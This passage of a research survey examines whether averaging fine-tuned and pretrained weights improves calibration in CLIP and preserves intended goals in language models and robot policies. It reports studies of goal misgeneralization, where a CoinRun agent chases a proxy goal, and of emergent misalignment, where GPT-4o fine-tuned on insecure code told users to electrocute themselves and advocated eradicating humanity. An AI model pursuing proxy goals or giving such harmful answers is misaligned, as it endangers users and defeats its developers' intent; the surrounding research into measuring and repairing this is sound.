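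The rest of the gain remains only because of ties. In the second row, the fine-tuned model's logits for the right class and one wrong class are equal, and the zero-shot model usually breaks the tie correctly. Real networks almost never produce exact ties, so with a large enough λ their mixture would give the same answers as the fine-tuned model.

The proposition concerns equal mixtures, but a smaller α can undo the imbalance. In this model, the zero-shot features are weighted in proportion to (1−α)² and the fine-tuned ones in proportion to α²λ². The two weights are equal at α = 1/(1+λ), which is 0.31 for λ = √5. This may partly explain why the CLIP mixtures peak near α = 0.4 on sketches.

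### Fine-tuning with less confidence

Lin and colleagues then tried to prevent the overconfidence, with a method they call BANG (balanced averaging). It changes the fine-tuning and then averages the result with the zero-shot model as usual. They used two known techniques:

- Label smoothing lowers the target probability for the right category, here from 1 to 0.9, and spreads the remaining 0.1 over the others. With ordinary labels, the loss keeps falling as the logit gap grows. With smoothed labels and 1,000 categories, it is lowest at a gap of log(0.9/(0.1/999)) ≈ 9.1, so there is no reward for going further.
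- Mixup blends pairs of training images and gives the blend a correspondingly blended label.

The results below are for the small CLIP model, whose zero-shot accuracy is 68.3% on ImageNet and 58.1% on average over the five shifts.

| Fine-tuning method | Fine-tuned, ImageNet | Fine-tuned, shifts | Mixture, ImageNet | Mixture, shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.3 | 53.8 | 81.7 | 63.0 |
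| Label smoothing | 82.0 | 54.3 | 82.1 | 63.9 |
| Mixup | 83.0 | 56.8 | 81.5 | 64.7 |
| Both | 82.9 | 56.6 | 81.6 | 64.9 |

Using both techniques raises the mixture's accuracy under shift by 1.9 points. Accuracy on ImageNet-A rises from 52.2% to 58.2%, which accounts for about 60% of that gain, while accuracy on ImageNet-V2 rises by only 0.3 points. This fits the overconfidence explanation, since the fine-tuned model's confidence was far above its accuracy on ImageNet-A. On ImageNet itself, the Mixup models beat their mixtures by 1.3 to 1.5 points, so for them the strong claim fails on reference data at this α.

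Mixup also made the fine-tuned model 3.0 points more accurate under shift. A better endpoint could improve the mixture for reasons unrelated to confidence.

Label smoothing alone is more informative, because it hardly changed the endpoint's accuracy under shift. With smoothing strengths of 0.05 and 0.20, the fine-tuned model was slightly worse than the ordinary one, at 53.6% and 53.7%, but the mixtures were better by 0.6 and 0.4 points, at 63.6% and 63.4%. These gains are the cleanest evidence that lower confidence helps, but they are small. Fine-tuning with changes to image colours also improved the mixture by 0.4 points without reducing overconfidence, although it raised the endpoint's accuracy by 0.4 points as well.

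BANG also raised the share of shifted images that the fine-tuned model gets wrong but the zero-shot model and the mixture get right, from 10.6% to 13.4%. This 2.8-point increase is larger than the 1.9-point rise in the mixture's accuracy, so the mixture must have lost about 0.9 points on other images.

### The rescaling control

To separate the effect of calibration from the effect of a better endpoint, Lin and colleagues used the ordinary fine-tuned model and tried to change only its scale. In one version, they averaged all the earlier layers equally and gave the fine-tuned model's last layer a weight of α. In the other, they gave the fine-tuned model a weight of α in every layer. They tried α values of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and kept the best one for each shifted test set.

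Changing only the last layer gave 63.0%, the same as the ordinary mixture. Changing every layer gave 64.1%, which Lin and colleagues present as evidence that better calibration significantly improves averaging.

The second version uses the formula (1−α)θ0 + αθ1, which is the ordinary path. The control therefore searches for the best α on each test set, using that set's labels. In the 2021 sweep of the same small CLIP model, the five peaks average 63.9%, almost the same figure. Because the search included α = 0.5, the control could not have scored below the equal mixture.

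The extra 1.1 points are consistent with the fine-tuned model having too much influence at α = 0.5. But a smaller α would also help if the fine-tuned model were less accurate under shift, or if fine-tuning had moved the weights too far, and the control can't distinguish between these explanations. BANG's 64.9% is still higher, and Lin and colleagues got it without choosing a separate α for each test set.

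### Calibrating the models before combining them

Kumar and colleagues (2022) proposed calibrating the fine-tuned model with a temperature chosen on reference data before ensembling outputs. Lin and colleagues tested this temperature on the small CLIP model. It brought mean confidence close to accuracy on ImageNet, but on ImageNet-A confidence stayed above 0.6 while accuracy was below 0.4. One temperature cannot correct confidence on both datasets, because the model's accuracy falls much further than its confidence when the data change.

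Temperature scaling is also harder to apply to a weight average. Dividing the logits by T is the same as dividing the last layer by T, so the earlier layers keep their scale. Lin and colleagues found that such a last-layer correction did not help the average much.

Other researchers have added calibration to the goals of fine-tuning. *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Oh and colleagues, 2023) reports that its method, CaRot, had 1.51 points higher accuracy and 0.0123 lower ECE than the best existing fine-tuning methods it tested, averaged over the five shifted ImageNet sets. Accuracy and calibration improved together, so the comparison doesn't show whether one improvement caused the other. Similar methods exist for prompt tuning. For example, *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports gains on four of the shifted sets.

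*Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2025) corrects the fine-tuned model's confidence separately for each image, with no further training. The method compares the logits of the original and fine-tuned models and turns the difference into a positive scaling factor for that image. Across 11 datasets and five fine-tuning methods, this improved calibration on familiar and unseen categories and under distribution shift.

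Rescaling the fine-tuned model's logits image by image never changes the predicted category, so the model's accuracy stays the same. This would make it a better control than BANG for testing the claim that overconfidence limits the gain from averaging. One could average the rescaled logits with the zero-shot model's and measure accuracy under shift. Any improvement over the same average without rescaling would have to come from the change in confidence.

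## Evidence from language models and robot policies on intended goals

The CLIP experiments score single answers. Chat assistants and robot controllers act over many steps, and developers want them to keep pursuing the intended goal after someone fine-tunes them on a narrow task. Mixing back toward the pretrained weights keeps a classifier accurate on unfamiliar pictures, so it might also preserve an agent's goal in unfamiliar situations. (A model's goal here means the outcome that its behaviour tends to bring about across situations, whatever goes on inside it.)

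### Two ways of losing the intended goal

Goal misgeneralization happens when a model keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player must get through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent still got past the obstacles but often ran by the coin and on to the end. Reaching the end is a proxy, a goal that coincides with the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere.

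Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour caused by narrow fine-tuning. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, define it by three conditions. Fine-tuning must increase misaligned behaviour on prompts outside the training domain, the content of that behaviour must also lie outside the domain, and the change must not simply be a loss of ability. In the original case, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code. The model then told users to electrocute themselves and advocated eradicating humanity in answer to prompts unrelated to programming.

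The effect doesn't appear in every model. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o, where misalignment rose by 13.4 percentage points on their own benchmark and by 23.1 points on a test of deception. They also fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, separately, on secure code. Only two, each with over 200 billion weights, were significantly more misaligned after insecure code in both training runs.

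A misaligned language model usually started as one trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. That earlier model, with weights θ0, behaves acceptably and corresponds to the zero-shot model. The CoinRun agent learned the game from scratch, so there was no competent earlier version to mix it with.

### What the theories predict

Suppose the intended goal calls for action A and the proxy calls for action B. A model's margin is its score for A minus its score for B, so the model takes the intended action when its margin is positive. If the weight average behaves like an output ensemble, its margin is (1−α) times the zero-shot margin plus α times the fine-tuned margin. The last two rows of the table do the same for the new skill, with A as the right move and B as a wrong one. We chose the table's numbers for illustration.

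| Situation | Zero-shot margin | Fine-tuned margin | Mixture takes action A when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models follow the proxy | −2 | −3 | never |
| Only the fine-tuned model follows the proxy | +1 | −3 | α is below 0.25 |
| New skill, learned strongly | −1 | +4 | α is above 0.20 |
| New skill, learned weakly | −1 | +1 | α is above 0.50 |

In the first row, no mixture helps, because an average of two negative numbers is negative. Both endpoints share the error, so averaging cannot remove it, as with the colour rule in ColoredMNIST. This is likely if the intended goal and the proxy agreed throughout both pretraining and fine-tuning.

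If only the fine-tuned model follows the proxy, mixing in enough of the zero-shot model restores the intended action but weakens the new skill. Mixtures with α between 0.20 and 0.25 have both the skill and the intended goal when the skill was strongly learned, but no mixture has both when it was weakly learned. In general, such a range exists only if the zero-shot model's margin for the intended goal times the fine-tuned model's margin for the skill exceeds the product of the two negative margins (the zero-shot model's for the skill and the fine-tuned model's for the goal). The ensemble account therefore doesn't imply that mixing preserves goals.

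Under the shrinkage account, averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones undoes the same share of every change fine-tuning made. Skill and misbehaviour therefore decline together gradually as the original weights count for more, and the average beats both endpoints only where fine-tuning went too far. Early stopping can do better if the network learns the skill before the misbehaviour. For example, if the curvature of the loss is 1 in the direction of the skill and 0.1 in the direction of the misbehaviour, gradient flow has made 95% of the first change and 26% of the second by time t = 3.

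On the feature account, averaging helps only where the two models' errors differ, for example if one proxy draws the zero-shot model to action B and another draws the fine-tuned model to action C. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, extended the feature model to two models trained on different tasks. Each uses n spurious features, of which they share n_o, and p again measures how often features fail. Compared with two tasks that have no labels in common, two tasks with the same labels gain an extra

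F(√2·(1−p)·n/√(n+n_o)) − F((1−p)·√n)

in accuracy from averaging, where F is the same rising function as before. With n = 20 and p = 0.9, the first argument is 0.63 if the models share no features and the second is 0.45. If they share all 20, both are 0.45 and the gain is zero. The first term matches the feature model's formula for an output ensemble. Its formula for a weight average is less favourable, and there the gain has already vanished once the models share half of their features.

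The flatness account makes no clear prediction about goals. Where the goal and the proxy call for the same actions, following either one gives the same training loss, so the model at the centre of a flat region could follow either.

### Language models fine-tuned on harmless tasks

The simplest test is to take a language model trained to refuse harmful requests and fine-tune it on a harmless task, which often weakens the refusals. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, did this with Llama 3 (8 billion weights), Gemma 2 (2 billion) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion). They fine-tuned each on four tasks (reasoning, medical dialogue, writing code and calling software tools), with three random seeds, then mixed each fine-tuned model with the original. They used an automatic classifier to measure the share of harmful requests that each model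 complied with.

Fine-tuning raised compliance with harmful requests for every model and task. Mixing often brought compliance back to near the original model's level while keeping or raising the task score. Some mixtures therefore beat both endpoints on the task, but mixtures did not generally beat the original model on harmful compliance. They also recovered most of Llama 3's lost ability to follow detailed instructions. Farn and colleagues chose α by performance on the new task, so the safety gain did not come from tuning α on the safety tests.

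They also compared mixing with weight decay and dropout, two standard ways of limiting overfitting. They fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small extra matrices whose product is added to them. Weight decay on those matrices pulls the model toward θ0, so it acts as a shrinkage penalty. It reduced harmful compliance only slightly, and mixing gave a better balance, as it had with CLIP.

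Refusing harmful requests is only a small part of what developers mean by an intended goal. Farn and colleagues used direct requests, with no attempts to trick the model, and their classifier's labels were coarse. They also warn that the mixture may inherit any unsafe behaviour the original model has. This is the shared error in the first row of the table.

### Models before and after training on human preferences

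Here fine-tuning teaches the intended behaviour, and the zero-shot model has the abilities worth keeping. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that score highly under a reward model. This training can weaken the model's other abilities, a loss that researchers call the alignment tax.

Lin and colleagues measured this tax on OpenLLaMA-3B, a language model with three billion weights. They mixed the weights from just before and just after RLHF and tested the result on common-sense questions, reading comprehension and translation. They also tried early stopping, penalties on distance from the earlier weights, distillation and LoRA. Every method recovered some ability but lost some reward. Mixing gave the best trade-off in nearly all comparisons, but with one α for the whole network, the mixture's reward lay between those of the models before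 and after RLHF.

The result changed when they averaged only the first eight of the 26 layers and left the others as they were after RLHF. This raised both the reward and the language scores, and the reward was higher than at either endpoint. Their explanation is that early layers hold features useful for many tasks, such as representations of words, so mixing the two models helps more there. The experiment fits that explanation but doesn't measure which features the layers share.

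They then gave each third of the network its own α, chosen to maximise the reward for a given average α. The table compares two larger RLHF-trained models with their mixtures. The win rate is the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to its own.

| Model | Win rate | Reading | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10 | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| Its mixture | 9.32 | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
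| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3 | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| Its mixture | 11.5 | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

Both mixtures beat the RLHF model on all four measures, though some margins are tiny. The comparison leaves out the models from before RLHF, which may well be better at reading and translation, so these figures can't show that the mixtures beat both endpoints on those abilities.

The reward is also an imperfect measure of the goal, because the reward model only approximates what people want. A mixture with a lower reward might be less helpful, or it might have lost a habit that the reward model scores too highly, such as giving long answers.

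In *WARM* (2024), Ramé and colleagues proposed averaging the weights of several fine-tuned reward models, and Lin and colleagues describe the result as a more resilient reward model. The theories predict that averaging will cancel errors that differ between the reward models. But if people's ratings favour long answers, every reward model trained on those ratings will probably learn to favour them, and so will the average. *WARM* leaves the pretrained network out of the average, so it doesn't test mixing back toward θ0. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, mixing far back toward the pretrained network made reward models worse.

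### Returning part of the way from emergent misalignment

Scaling a LoRA adapter moves the model along the path between the original and fine-tuned weights. If the original weights are W and the adapter adds a matrix D, then W + αD = (1−α)W + α(W + D). Many experiments on emergent misalignment use LoRA, so researchers can test a mixture just by multiplying the adapter by α.

*LARA* (2026) did this with a related adapter, which adds a correction to the network's internal activations instead of its weights. As the adapter's strength rose from 0 to 1, perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) moved steadily from the original model's value to the fine-tuned model's, so no intermediate setting beat both models. The experiment did not test misaligned models, and average perplexity could change smoothly while some rare behaviour changed abruptly.

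For misaligned models, the closest evidence comes from other ways of staying near θ0. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during its roughly 40 training steps and looked for the last copy that was not significantly more misaligned than a model trained on secure code. In the seven runs with emergent misalignment, that copy had learned an average of 93% of the insecure-coding skill (range 75% to 100%). In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, misalignment stayed near zero until step 8, by which point the model had learned 93% of the skill, and then rose sharply.

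If the skill generally comes first, linear theory favours early stopping over mixing, as in the curvature example above. But the 93% is probably somewhat too high, because Schreiber and Goldstein chose each stopping point using the same misalignment benchmark that defined success, which is like choosing α on the shifted test set. There may also be real differences that 720 answers per model were too few to detect.

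Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found less separation between skill and misbehaviour. Across several models and narrow datasets, misalignment mostly grew as training loss fell. They then fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on risky financial advice, using learning rates that fell smoothly, restarted or cycled up and down. No schedule gave a clearly better-aligned model at the same or a lower training loss.

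The two results can both be right. A skill score can level off before the training loss does, because a model may write insecure code almost every time while its loss can still fall. The subject matter also differs. Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment was harder to separate from the skill when they trained on medical data, which is closer in meaning to the harmful behaviour, and bad financial advice may be similar. Training-time penalties also seem to have limits. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) compared several methods and found that mixing selected safety examples into the fine-tuning data worked best overall.

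Restoring only part of the original model's computation can remove much of the misbehaviour. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with three billion weights on three kinds of harmful advice. They then chose five attention heads, which pass information between positions in a text, and replaced their outputs with the original model's while the fine-tuned model wrote its answers. The table gives the percentage of answers that were misaligned but coherent.

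| Fine-tuned on | Fine-tuned model | Five chosen heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical advice | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Risky financial advice | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Extreme sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

Five heads are less than 1% of the model's 576, so the misbehaviour depends heavily on a few parts of the model. Averaging with a single α would undo the same share of the fine-tuning everywhere, including where it did no harm. The evidence is thin, with 16 answers to each of nine prompts. The method replaces activations, so it has to run both models, and the repaired models still misbehaved in 11% to 23% of answers.

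More training can also undo the effect. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) built a grid of three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They misaligned models on one cell of the grid, then fine-tuned them on good answers from any cell. In most cases misalignment fell to near zero, even when the good answers came from a different task. The good behaviour was evidently easy to recover, which fits the case where only the fine-tuned model errs. The result doesn't show that moving the weights in a straight line back towards θ0 would recover that behaviour while keeping the new skill.

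### Robot policies

A robot policy is a network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (Yadav, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest case of a mixture beating both endpoints on behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned a policy, pretrained on about 76,000 demonstrations in 564 scenes plus other robot data, to wipe a whiteboard (50 demonstrations) or put plates in a rack (100 demonstrations). They then tested on a real robot arm with new objects, backgrounds and camera angles.

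Ordinary fine-tuning methods succeeded 70–80% of the time in the setting of the demonstrations, but only 30–50% of the time on unseen variations. The mixtures reached over 60% on the plates and close to 80% on the whiteboard, higher than both the pretrained and fine-tuned policies. Yadav and colleagues tuned α on one unfamiliar scene, choosing among 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and kept that value for two others. Each evaluation had ten trials, which would give a standard error of about 15 points at a 60% success rate if every trial were pass-or-fail. Partial credit for unfinished attempts reduces the error somewhat. The large gains are believable, but small differences between methods are unreliable with so few trials.

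In a simulator, they swept α from 0 to 1 on three other tasks. Mixtures close to the pretrained policy almost always failed, because that policy could barely do the new tasks, but those closer to the fine-tuned policy outperformed it. The useful values of α were also high in the detector results. Mixing only the language-model part of the policy worked about as well as mixing everything. On one task, the best α for that part was 0.8, with the vision and movement parts fully fine-tuned.

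The results are also evidence against simple shrinkage as the explanation. On one simulated task, a lower learning rate kept the policy closer to the pretrained one and preserved more of its old abilities, but made it worse on unseen variations of the new task. The weights followed a strongly curved path during fine-tuning, so the mixture was not close to any point that early stopping could have reached. The gain from mixing grew with the amount of pretraining data, as expected if the pretrained policy contributes general knowledge. Yadav and colleagues say they do not fully understand why the method works.

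The whiteboard scoring sheet gives 0.2 for picking up the eraser and 1.0 for erasing at least 90% of the text, so a low score could mean that the robot fumbled the eraser or that it skilfully did something else. A second test, on 44 older tasks with 17 instructions in nine scenes, gives better evidence about goals, because a policy that wiped whatever was in front of it, regardless of the instruction, would fail. The mixtures did about as well as the pretrained policy, so they preserved its response to instructions without improving on it. But a failure by the fine-tuned policy could come from lost skill as easily as from a habit of doing the new task.

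Averaging the weights of two competent driving policies can also change their style of action gradually. In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one pretrained traffic model in two directions, toward realistic driving and toward driving that provokes accidents in simulated tests. Averaging the two sets of weights produced a continuous range of behaviour from natural to aggressive. The experiment is not evidence for the strong claim, because it aimed for points between the endpoints and neither endpoint was the pretrained model.

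### Why accuracy on shifted images is weak evidence about goals

An image classifier gives one answer per picture, whereas an agent shows its goal in a sequence of actions. Suppose a CoinRun level takes 100 moves, and collecting the coin requires one jump that running to the end does not. Two agents could make the same choice on the other 99 moves and still have different goals. A weight average could therefore choose better moves on average without changing whether the agent gets the coin. An agent's moves also determine what it sees next, while a classifier's mistake on one picture has no effect on the next. A weight average may therefore reach situations that neither endpoint visits, and errors measured on the endpoints may not predict its own.

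Misbehaviour can also appear abruptly along the path. In the example margins, the second row falls steadily from +1 to −3, but the action switches all at once at α = 0.25. Random sampling of answers blurs the switch, and different prompts switch at different points, so an average over many prompts can look smooth even if each one changes suddenly. The sharp rise at step 8 in DeepSeek-V3.1 occurred along a training run, and there may be no similar jump along the straight line to θ0, but it is still a reason not to test only a few values of α.

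Low loss along the line doesn't rule out such a change. Zhou, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking at the Right Size* that straight paths of low loss join pretrained language models to their further-trained versions. That supports locality, but a loss averaged over a large body of ordinary text barely reflects a behaviour that appears in a few answers.

A single misalignment score has a similar weakness. Domingues and colleagues tested eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets, using 3,202 test items that covered eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate differed widely in which behaviours had increased. A mixture with a low overall rate might have reduced toxic answers but left deception unchanged. The mixture might also look safe because it has become incoherent, so their benchmark measures ability,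 coherence and refusals separately.

### Experiments that would test the predictions

None of these studies mixes weights in a setting where goal misgeneralization is known to occur. CoinRun would allow a direct test. An agent could be pretrained on levels with the coin in random places until it collects the coin reliably, then fine-tuned on levels with new obstacles and the coin always at the end. The test levels would have the new obstacles and the coin elsewhere. The test would count, at each of 21 values of α, how often the agent collects the coin, how often it passes the coin and reaches the end (the wrong goal), and how often the obstacles stop it (lost skill).

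Two changes to pretraining would distinguish the theories. If the coin were at the end in pretraining too, both models should follow the same proxy, and no mixture should collect the coin much more often than the better endpoint. If the coin were instead always beside some distinctive object in pretraining, the two models should follow different proxies, and under the feature account some mixture should collect the coin more often than either model. An output ensemble of the two models would show how much of any gain comes from averaging in general, and early-stopped copies would test the shrinkage account. The researchers would need to fix α before looking at the test levels.

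For emergent misalignment, one could train a LoRA adapter on insecure code, scale it from 0 to 1, and measure insecure coding, coherence and each kind of misbehaviour at every step. The test prompts should vary in both task and subject, because Askin and colleagues found that misalignment spreads more readily to prompts that share the task than to those that share the subject. An adapter trained on secure code would be the control. If insecure coding and misbehaviour decline together as the adapter is scaled down, the result would fit the gradual loss of both that shrinkage predicts. If misbehaviour declines first, mixing could remove most of it while keeping most of the narrow skill, and a comparison with early-stopped adapters at equal skill would show which method removes more misbehaviour.
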